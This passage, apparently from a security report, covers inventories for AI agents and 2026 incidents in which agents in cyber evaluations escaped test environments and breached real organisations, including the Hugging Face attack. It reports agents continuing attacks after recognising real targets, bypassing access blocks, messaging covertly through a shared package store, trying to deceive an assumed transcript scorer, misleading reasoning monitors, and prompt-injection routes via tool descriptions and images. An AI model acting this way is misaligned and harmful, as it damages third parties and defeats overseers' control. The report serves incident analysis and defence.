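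AgentRiskBOM's designers tested the format by using it to describe 13 open-source agents, including the coding assistant Aider and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT. All 13 descriptions followed the format. The designers then checked whether each kind of list had the fields a reviewer would need to notice 14 categories of risk. AgentRiskBOM had the fields for all the applicable categories, compared with 10.5 per cent for an ordinary SBOM and 20.9 per cent for an AI bill of materials. This mostly confirms that AgentRiskBOM covers the risks its designers had in mind. Nobody attacked the agents, and the comparison didn't include the G7 list with its data flow element.

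Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the lists, such as adding a tool or turning off logging, and their software found and correctly classified every one. They acknowledge that this result covers only changes recorded in the list. If a developer gives the office assistant a more powerful credential and forgets to update the entry, the software can't detect the change.

The format also produces a risk score from factors such as autonomy, data sensitivity and missing safeguards. A second scoring method ranked the 13 agents in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. But the two methods gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", to only 46 per cent of the agents. The score might help a security team decide which agent to examine first, but it is too uncertain to settle whether an agent is safe enough to use.

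#### Semantic MCP-BOM

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) focuses on the tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. Its Semantic MCP-BOM lists each tool's description and accepted inputs, and marks inputs that could be dangerous, such as an email's recipient. It also records whether a tool reads protected data or sends data out, whether the server checks requests, and whether it keeps useful logs.

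The researchers built servers for email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, each in a deliberately insecure version and a safer one. They then looked for four kinds of mistake that should be visible without running the agent: tool descriptions that tell the model where to send data, which an attacker could alter; inputs that accept any destination; missing logs; and servers that rely on the agent to check dangerous requests.

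Pairing six servers with four mistakes gave 24 cases, 12 of which contained a mistake. A list of component names revealed none of these mistakes. Adding the tools' input formats made no difference, because software also needs information about which inputs are dangerous. The full Semantic MCP-BOM revealed all 12 but also produced nine false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.727, only slightly better than the 0.667 a program would score by reporting a mistake in every case.

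Hao and Tan also use the list to calculate how much risk remains after a developer adds safeguards:

```
residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)
```

Exposure is a weighted count of the features that make a server dangerous, such as tools that can send data out. Hao and Tan chose the weights by hand. Control coverage is the share of that exposure for which the list records a safeguard, and residual risk is the exposure left uncovered. The email server had an exposure of 14 in both versions. Its coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.70 in the safer version, so its residual risk fell from 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 to 14 × 0.30 = 4.2.

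The residual risk score did not always match the results of attacks. For the document server, the score fell from 15.75 to 5.40, while the attack success rate rose from 8.3 to 25 per cent. This task had only 36 runs, so the increase could partly be chance, but a company that looked only at the score would have believed the server was about two thirds safer. For the email server, the attack success rate did fall, from 33.3 per cent to zero.

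Some failures appear only when the agent runs. In one experiment, an attacker hid a destination in an image, and the agent read it and sent a Microsoft Teams message there. This happened in all five runs with the vulnerable server and in none with the safer one, which still processed the image and sent the message, but without using the hidden address. A component list for either server would show a tool that reads images and a tool that sends messages. Hao and Tan therefore require a trace of the run before they report that data moved from one tool to another.

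The formats would help with different questions about the office assistant:

| Question | G7 list | AgentRiskBOM | Semantic MCP-BOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a malicious version of LiteLLM? | Yes | Through a linked SBOM | Only if LiteLLM is part of a listed tool server |
| Can it email a stranger without approval? | Only if somebody adds this under security controls | Yes | Partly, by showing whether the email tool checks recipients |
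| Does its file credential open every folder? | No specific element | Yes | No specific field |
| Has a supplier changed a tool's description? | No specific element | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes, by comparing descriptions |
| Did it send private text to an outsider yesterday? | No | No | Only with a trace attached |

A company could start with the G7 list and add authority fields for agents that hold powerful credentials. AgentRiskBOM suits this approach because it is meant to supplement existing lists. The evidence that AgentRiskBOM improves security in practice is weak, but LiteLLM's GitHub token is a good reason to record what credentials allow.

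### Keeping the list current

An inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the system without updating the list. Dutta and Moharir cite studies in which software professionals valued SBOMs but had trouble producing and maintaining them. Agents make maintenance harder because a user can add a tool in seconds. The practical answer is to generate a new list automatically with every build and whenever an agent gains a tool or permission, though this does not help with agents nobody registered.

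An attacker who controls the build system may also be able to alter its records. In October the attacker used a third LiteLLM engineer's account to delete logs of the malicious release. A company should therefore store its inventories somewhere the build system can't change them. The G7 elements include a digital signature, which would reveal later changes to a list but would not prove that the original entries were accurate.

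The G7 group says that an inventory is not sufficient and has to be used with vulnerability scanners and security advisories. PyPI recommends lock files, which specify the exact version and hash of each package to install. An inventory records that version 1.82.8 is present, whereas a lock file made the day before would have stopped the installer from choosing it. PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release. A three-day delay would have avoided the malicious PyPI packages in both March and October, although companies need an exception for urgent security fixes.

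### What suppliers leave out

Suppliers may refuse to provide details because they regard them as trade secrets or fear that attackers will use them. A shared list can omit passwords and unpatched flaws, as with the map of CaMeL's design, but suppliers will still have other information they don't want to publish. The G7 group allows "unknown" as an entry, which makes it possible to produce a list despite these gaps, but a supplier could also follow the format and reveal very little.

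A field honestly marked "unknown" has some value because it shows a buyer which information is missing. The buyer can then ask for it and decide whether to keep the product away from sensitive data. This works better for a large customer that can refuse to buy than for a small company with no bargaining power. Dutta and Moharir also allow unknown fields, because they expect companies to reject a format that requires them to disclose confidential instructions or credentials.

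Even open-source agents leave investigators with large gaps. In Dutta and Moharir's sample, coding agents scored an average of 34.6 out of 100 for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, and agents that mainly retrieve documents scored 21.0. The scores reflect missing logs, uncontrolled changes to instructions and a lack of information about where components came from. The sample has only 13 agents, and a company using one could add its own logging. But anyone can read these agents' code, while customers of a closed product such as Copilot cannot read its code.

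### Names, versions and behaviour

A company cannot tell from a component's name and version how the component will behave. For ordinary software, a version number normally identifies fixed code, although the October attack showed how a malicious release can look official. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that the attacker made LiteLLM's release system build from a repository called "Berri-AI", which differs from the real "BerriAI" only by a hyphen. The system then signed the resulting package, so the signature correctly showed that the package came from LiteLLM's release system, even though it contained malware.

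A language model's provider may keep changing the service without changing its name. Even when the company has the model's files and can verify their hash, a false note in the office assistant's memory can change what the assistant does without changing any component's name, version or hash.

For this reason, a model entry in an inventory is much weaker evidence than a LiteLLM entry. If the inventory lists LiteLLM version 1.82.8, the security team has enough reason to isolate the computer and replace its credentials. A model entry might lead the team to known weaknesses, but they would have to test the whole assistant to learn whether an attacker could exploit them.

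An inventory is most useful when somebody has already identified a malicious or vulnerable component, because a current list can save the company days of searching for it. The list is more useful still if each entry names the person responsible and the credentials the component can reach, without including the credentials themselves. When the LiteLLM advisory arrived, a company with those details could have begun replacing the right keys that afternoon.

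## Agents that reached outside systems without their operators noticing

A system diagram, like an outdated inventory, can be wrong. In 2026, several AI developers learned that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations' systems, in several cases months earlier. The developers had believed that the test environments were not connected to the internet.

Most of the agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The testers invent a company, hide a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of its machines, and tell the model to break in and fetch it. They run the model without the filters that stop released models from helping with attacks, to see what the model itself can do, so only the test environment keeps the agent away from real systems.

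In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz link breaches by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to tests involving Irregular, an evaluation company. Google later confirmed breaches during an Irregular test too.

### How long each discovery took

The disclosures began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own earlier tests. It found suspicious runs on the first day, 23 July, and had identified three incidents by 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

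The table gives four dates for each case. An empty cell means that the date is unknown.

| Case | When it happened | Developer found out | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | | 9 September |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | | By late July | | 4 August |
| Meta | | Late July | | 5 August |
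| Google | May | Late July | | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | |

The late July dates are based on an Irregular spokesperson's statement, reported in The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, that all the relevant developers heard about the problem then.

Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to discover the earliest of its April incidents. It sent notices to the organisations three days after identifying all three incidents, but had still not reached one organisation by 30 July. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the access. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August, so it knew for between 10 and 40 days before telling the government.

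AI developers followed no common rule for disclosing these incidents publicly. Google had known about the breaches for about seven weeks before the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It had told the three companies and the US authorities, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected the mistake. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers yet to disclose a security lapse.

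Meta confirmed its incident on the day The Information reported it. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters published the story, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The table may therefore be missing incidents that no journalist has asked about.

### Different accounts of the same open connection

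In the Irregular tests, the developers believed a connection was closed when it was open. The Medicare case had a different cause.

| Case | What the developer believed | What was true | Where the gap arose | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | The agents had no internet access | Machines in the exercises could reach the internet | Between Anthropic and Irregular | Searches of old transcripts |
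| OpenAI, Irregular test | The test was closed to the internet | It was open, and a real website had the target's name | Irregular's test environment | |
| Meta | The test was closed to the internet | It was open | Irregular's configuration, according to Meta | Notice from Irregular |
| Google | The test was isolated | It was open, and a real company had the target's name | Irregular's test environment | Notice from Irregular |
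| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Presumably, that a research agent would keep to public pages | The agent entered non-public areas | Access rules on somebody else's site | |

The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* repeats a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the other company's internal environment. Meta's spokesman blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, but that does not explain why Meta itself did not notice the breach. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment and real-time detection were adequate.

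Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction to that effect. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some realistic tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. The company plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. When one company builds an environment and another runs its model there, each can easily assume that the other has checked the connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular explains who was responsible for checking it.

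Irregular had also given an invented target company the same name as a real website. It normally checks for such overlaps, but the site was little known and the first review missed it. Some agents that had trouble reaching the invented company found the real one. Google's agent got into the real company in one run. In two other runs, it searched for the name, found other companies' login details in public places, and used them.

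Irregular maintains that all the disclosures after Anthropic's concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. The shared name, which also appears in Google's and OpenAI's accounts, fits this claim. Anthropic's account fits it less well, because its three July incidents came from three different scenarios, all with open connections. The unintended internet access therefore seems to have been a wider problem than the shared name.

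Four developers were exposed to Irregular's mistakes because they all used it as a supplier, but sharing a supplier also helped the warning spread. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular had alerted the other developers by the end of the month.

### A false statement in the prompt

Anthropic mistakenly believed that the agents were in a simulation without internet access, and it told them so in their instructions. It also set no limits on where they could look for the flag. An agent that came across a real system therefore had a reason to treat it as part of the exercise.

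The three models in the July incidents responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs, recognised that it was real, and continued. Anthropic first reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data, then added in September that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

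In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It changed its assessment in September, after it re-ran the models from points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now identifies two faults in its models: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would interrupt its task, and recklessness. It also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because they relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

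The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. This is a reason to be cautious about Google's claim that its model "acted appropriately" by stopping in all three cases. Three stops are better evidence than one, but Google declined to name the version involved, and the model stopped only after it had broken in.

Anthropic still thinks none of its incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. The faults in the models explain why the agents did so much once the connection was open.

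### Why the first search missed an incident

Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, before the other three, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent could not reach its target and tried to abort the task. The command failed because the harness, the software that runs the model through the test, was misconfigured. The agent then broke into outside systems.

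The July search covered 141,006 runs that Anthropic chose because it believed their agents could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs that had also had access. The incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which environments were connected, and a similar gap in its knowledge then kept one incident out of the July search.

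The second search relied much less on that knowledge. Software searched about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to cyber security, for signs of internet access such as public addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents that Anthropic found in July, which involved 6 of the 141,006 runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of those six runs.

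Irregular points out that its agents are supposed to attack computers, so monitoring tools built to recognise attacks also flag the legitimate parts of a test. The real breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The destination of the traffic would have been a better warning than the agent's behaviour, because any connection to an outside address is a fault in a test that is supposed to be sealed.

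The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks either.

### How a correct diagram becomes false

Configuration drift occurs when a system's actual settings gradually diverge from its documented ones. It usually comes from small changes that each make sense at the time.

Suppose the company with the office assistant tests every new version in a sealed copy of the system. The diagram shows no outward channels, and therefore no paths for data theft. A developer turns on web access to install a package and forgets to turn it off. With three untrusted inputs, three private stores and one open channel, the copy now has 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 possible paths, but the diagram still shows none. If the team uses this copy as the template for later tests, those tests will have the open connection too.

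A diagram can also become wrong even if nobody at the company changes anything. Irregular warns that somebody may register a real website under an invented company's name after the testers have checked it. An agent that searches for the name a month later would then find a real business, while the diagram still labels it a "fictional target".

The available accounts do not establish that drift caused the 2026 incidents. The misunderstanding about internet access may have existed from the first run, in which case the description was never true. A reader cannot tell from the diagram alone whether it is outdated or was wrong from the start. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot's sandbox was also inaccurate, since it described outgoing traffic as blocked when researchers could send data out.

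### Trying the connection before each run

The simplest way to find out whether a connection is closed is to try to use it. A team could add a check like this to the software that starts each test:

```
before each run:
    for every machine the agent can reach:
        try to contact the company's own test server on the internet
        if the server receives anything:  cancel the run and alert a person
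    otherwise:  record the result and the time, then start
```

The check tests how the system behaves that day, which may differ from the intended design shown in the diagram. It also works in another company's environment. Anthropic could have run such a check in Irregular's environment without knowing how Irregular had built it or which company was responsible for the network settings. After an incident, the saved results would help investigators work out when the connection opened and which runs to examine.

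Checking every machine matters because Anthropic says the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise. A check run only on the agent's starting machine might have passed while another machine it could reach was online.

A check that finds no outside connection gives limited assurance. It covers only the routes it tests, so a direct connection may fail while a package service still forwards requests to the outside. A setting can also change after the check, such as an hour into a day-long run. The check itself may be broken, so the team can run it in an environment they know is connected and confirm that it raises an alarm.

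When partners test Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now tells them to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the interface it uses to reach the model. Before a series of runs, partners should also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Irregular also wants to revalidate its environments before each run, including the names in them. Its customers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours, so checks that depend on a person are the most likely to be rushed or skipped when time is short.

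A connection check would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment, so their sandbox could have passed the check and still failed during the run.

### When the internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access. Reviewers examined 122 of its runs from July 2026 and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them (about 8 per cent). Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's tests, where it ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

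The institute's testers knew that the agents could reach the internet. This suggests that even a perfect network diagram would not have prevented the unsanctioned actions, because the agents took them using access they were supposed to have. Knowing about the connection did give reviewers a reason to examine the agents' outside activity, and the institute reported the incident on 4 August, at most five weeks after the runs.

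The institute's 8 per cent is not comparable with Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000. Irregular counted real-world incidents in tests where agents were supposed to stay inside the test environment, while the institute's reviewers counted every unsanctioned action in tests where agents could go online.

The Medicare case also seems to have involved an agent that was meant to be online. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. The agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Checking whether it could reach the internet would not have revealed a problem, since it needed internet access for its work.

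A useful check on such an agent has to test whether it is allowed to access what it requests. OpenAI could, for example, have given the agent a list of permitted sites and stopped it when a site refused a request. A list alone might not have been enough, because the public and non-public pages belonged to the same service. The repeated refusals were a clearer signal, and monitoring software could have ended the task in response. Services Australia, if it kept logs, could have seen the blocked requests, but could not have known from the logs alone that they came from an AI company's research agent.

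### What the developers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly stopped internal ones. The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that monitors agents during a test. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. While building these defences, Anthropic found more misconfigured sandboxes that its models had made use of, although none led to a breach of outside systems.

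Partners must now tell the model which targets and actions are permitted. Anthropic wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. Partners should also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when their target is offline. In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its intended target.

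Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on safer testing. Google changed its testing process with Irregular, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Meta promised to publish a full retrospective.

In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even a 30 per cent rate would make an open internet connection dangerous. Because the test was a simulation, the rates on the real internet could be quite different.

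The company also tried its new monitors on the old transcripts. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true and reported that nobody was being harmed. A record of network connections would have been harder to dismiss. Anthropic was testing its own tools on incidents it already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the tools would catch a new one.

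METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could look for cases that Anthropic's searches missed.

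## Reconstructing an attack by many agents: Hugging Face, July 2026

METR had already investigated an incident that no single organisation could explain from its own records. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its servers, but not who was behind the attack. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and reasoning, but took a week after the attack ended to realise that its agents were probably responsible.

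Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the METR report. Hugging Face had published its own technical timeline in late July.

### From the first message to the reports

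The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exercises that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. During the evaluation, agents left the isolated environment OpenAI had built for them.

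| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents in OpenAI's internal package store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, and they let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity makes the store unavailable; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards |
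| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence, and OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

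OpenAI employees had seen parts of this early. Around 26 May, a team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, responders linked a security alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. When the store failed a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or recognise why it mattered. They had the vulnerability blocked, and the evaluations restarted.

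Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People at OpenAI knew about the undocumented channel two weeks before the attack, but those deciding whether to restart the evaluations did not.

### What Hugging Face could see

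Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes.

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed 17,613 actions from the attack. The earliest was on 9 July, two days before the attackers entered the company's main systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives these dates from the company's timeline and discusses how the published accounts later changed.

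*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AI providers' safeguards unexpectedly hindered the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an openly available model, on its own hardware. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

Hugging Face could work out from the logs what the attackers had reached and what it had to repair. The attackers had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems and could change its private source code. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets.

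The logs were much less useful for identifying who was responsible. METR found that Hugging Face had rejected some agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so a connection from its servers was not suspicious in itself. The agents also worked through outside services, including a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

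Server logs also record commands without the reasons for them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do, but he was inferring its intentions from its behaviour. He also spoke of a single agent, while METR later counted about 700. Agents had shared stolen credentials with each other, so the same login could appear in the logs for many of them.

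### Matching the records

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack to its own evaluations.

Two days later, an alert that agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure prompted the company to investigate. According to OpenAI, those actions played no part in the Hugging Face attack. But while investigating them, its security team found that agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in somebody's account at an outside company, which the report calls Organization 1. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, and the two companies found three matches between their records.

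| Evidence | In OpenAI's records | In Hugging Face's records | Strength on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Among the files the agents had stored | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack | Moderate, since several attackers can obtain the same stolen credential |
| Name of a server | OpenAI's internal package store | The same name appeared in the investigation | Strong, since an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use it |
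| Storage account | The agents kept files there | The same account appeared in the investigation | Moderate, since its login details were public and others could have used it |

The assessments in the last column are inferred from how each item got into the records. Any one match could have another explanation, but all three would be hard to explain if the incidents were unrelated. OpenAI initially treated its agents' involvement as likely. The transcripts then provided much stronger evidence, because agents had described the break-in as they carried it out.

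Neither company could have made the match alone, because Hugging Face didn't know what was in OpenAI's files and OpenAI didn't know which credentials and server names Hugging Face had found. They compared the two because OpenAI reported the credentials to their owner. If OpenAI had just deleted them, the attack might have remained unexplained for longer.

### A channel that no diagram would show

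The package store was a copy of Artifactory, which companies use to distribute software packages internally. OpenAI provided it so that agents could install software without contacting public sites. Many agents shared the store and could create folders in it, and any of them could read the folder names, so they used those names to write messages to each other. A diagram of the evaluation would naturally show packages moving from the store to an agent, but it might not show these messages.

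A reviewer who read only one agent's trace might see that agent create an oddly named folder or list the store's contents. Either could be an ordinary attempt to fix a package problem. To see the effect of a message, the reviewer would need a second trace, in which another agent read the folder name and acted on it.

A reviewer investigating theft faces the same problem. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online, and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. A reviewer who read only a later agent's trace could see how that agent used a credential, but not how the group had obtained it. Neither that trace nor the first agent's would show how many other agents had the same credential.

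Some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. In one experiment, an agent tried to make its environment reset and never returned to the board. Someone reading only its transcript might suspect a technical fault or a bad decision, but earlier messages show that another agent had asked it to volunteer. METR also found one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced to it.

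With 1,200 agents sharing a store, 719,400 pairs (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2) could exchange messages. An accurate diagram of one agent and its package store could still omit all of these connections, because they exist only when many agents run at once.

A company could have the same blind spot with its AI office assistant. Suppose each of 200 employees has a separate copy, and all the copies can edit a shared folder of letter templates. One copy reads a malicious email that causes it to add an instruction to a template. Other copies later read the template and may follow the instruction, although none of them received the email. Each copy's log shows it opening a file it was allowed to open. To find this channel before an attack, the security team has to identify which resources several agents can both read and change.

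Reading traces one at a time can still reveal that something is wrong. The OpenAI agents discussed the message board openly in their reasoning, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which reads this reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were so explicit, but OpenAI is judging its own system against an attack it already understood. After an alert about one agent, the team would still have had to find the others and work out what they were planning.

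### How many agents took part, and why

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

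METR used a language model to identify participants, and the figure of 700 includes agents that helped without entering Hugging Face's servers, such as by searching the internet for exposed credentials.

In July the agents appeared to be after the benchmark's answers, and Fortune reported that they had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's reading of the transcripts suggests a more complicated motive, because the agents had already found a way to produce the secret text that would count as a correct answer. Greenblatt (2026) dates this discovery to the first four hours in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood with the same title as the full report.

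But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts. They expected it to reject correct answers obtained without using the intended flaw. Many therefore attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it.

METR had a language model examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These percentages are rough because many agents had several reasons and METR had no time to check the classifications closely. Still, so many agents were interested in the scorer that theft of answers is an incomplete explanation.

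The agents attacked another company partly to get around a transcript check, but according to METR, OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check transcripts. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Exercises that agents could not solve seem to have started much of this activity. OpenAI found 198 exercises out of 898 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the board. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible. This may be compatible with OpenAI's figure, because METR calls an exercise impossible if the intended flaw cannot be used, and a model may have found the answer to some of these in another way.

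METR found strong evidence that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

### How the outside investigators sampled the records

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their main sources were a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Most of the message board entries were small pieces of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

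The investigators' first large set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

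With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. They found the likely agent for six more and none for the last. METR concludes that agents in the set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because 99 matches in 100 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share as low as about 94.5 per cent. The test would also miss agents that read the board without writing to it, or that communicated somewhere else.

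The messages were hard to attribute because agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. The investigators were unsure at first whether a name always belonged to the same agent, but became more confident once they had enough transcripts to check.

They also had to estimate when most actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They found the points where an agent had seen the current time and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but one estimate was off by about nine hours. The order of events across several agents is therefore less certain where agents rarely saw the time.

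Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. METR also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

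The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the models' training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR could not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, so it does not know what they would have done with more time.

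OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, but outsiders cannot check them against the full records.

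### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts agree on the main course of events but differ on several details.

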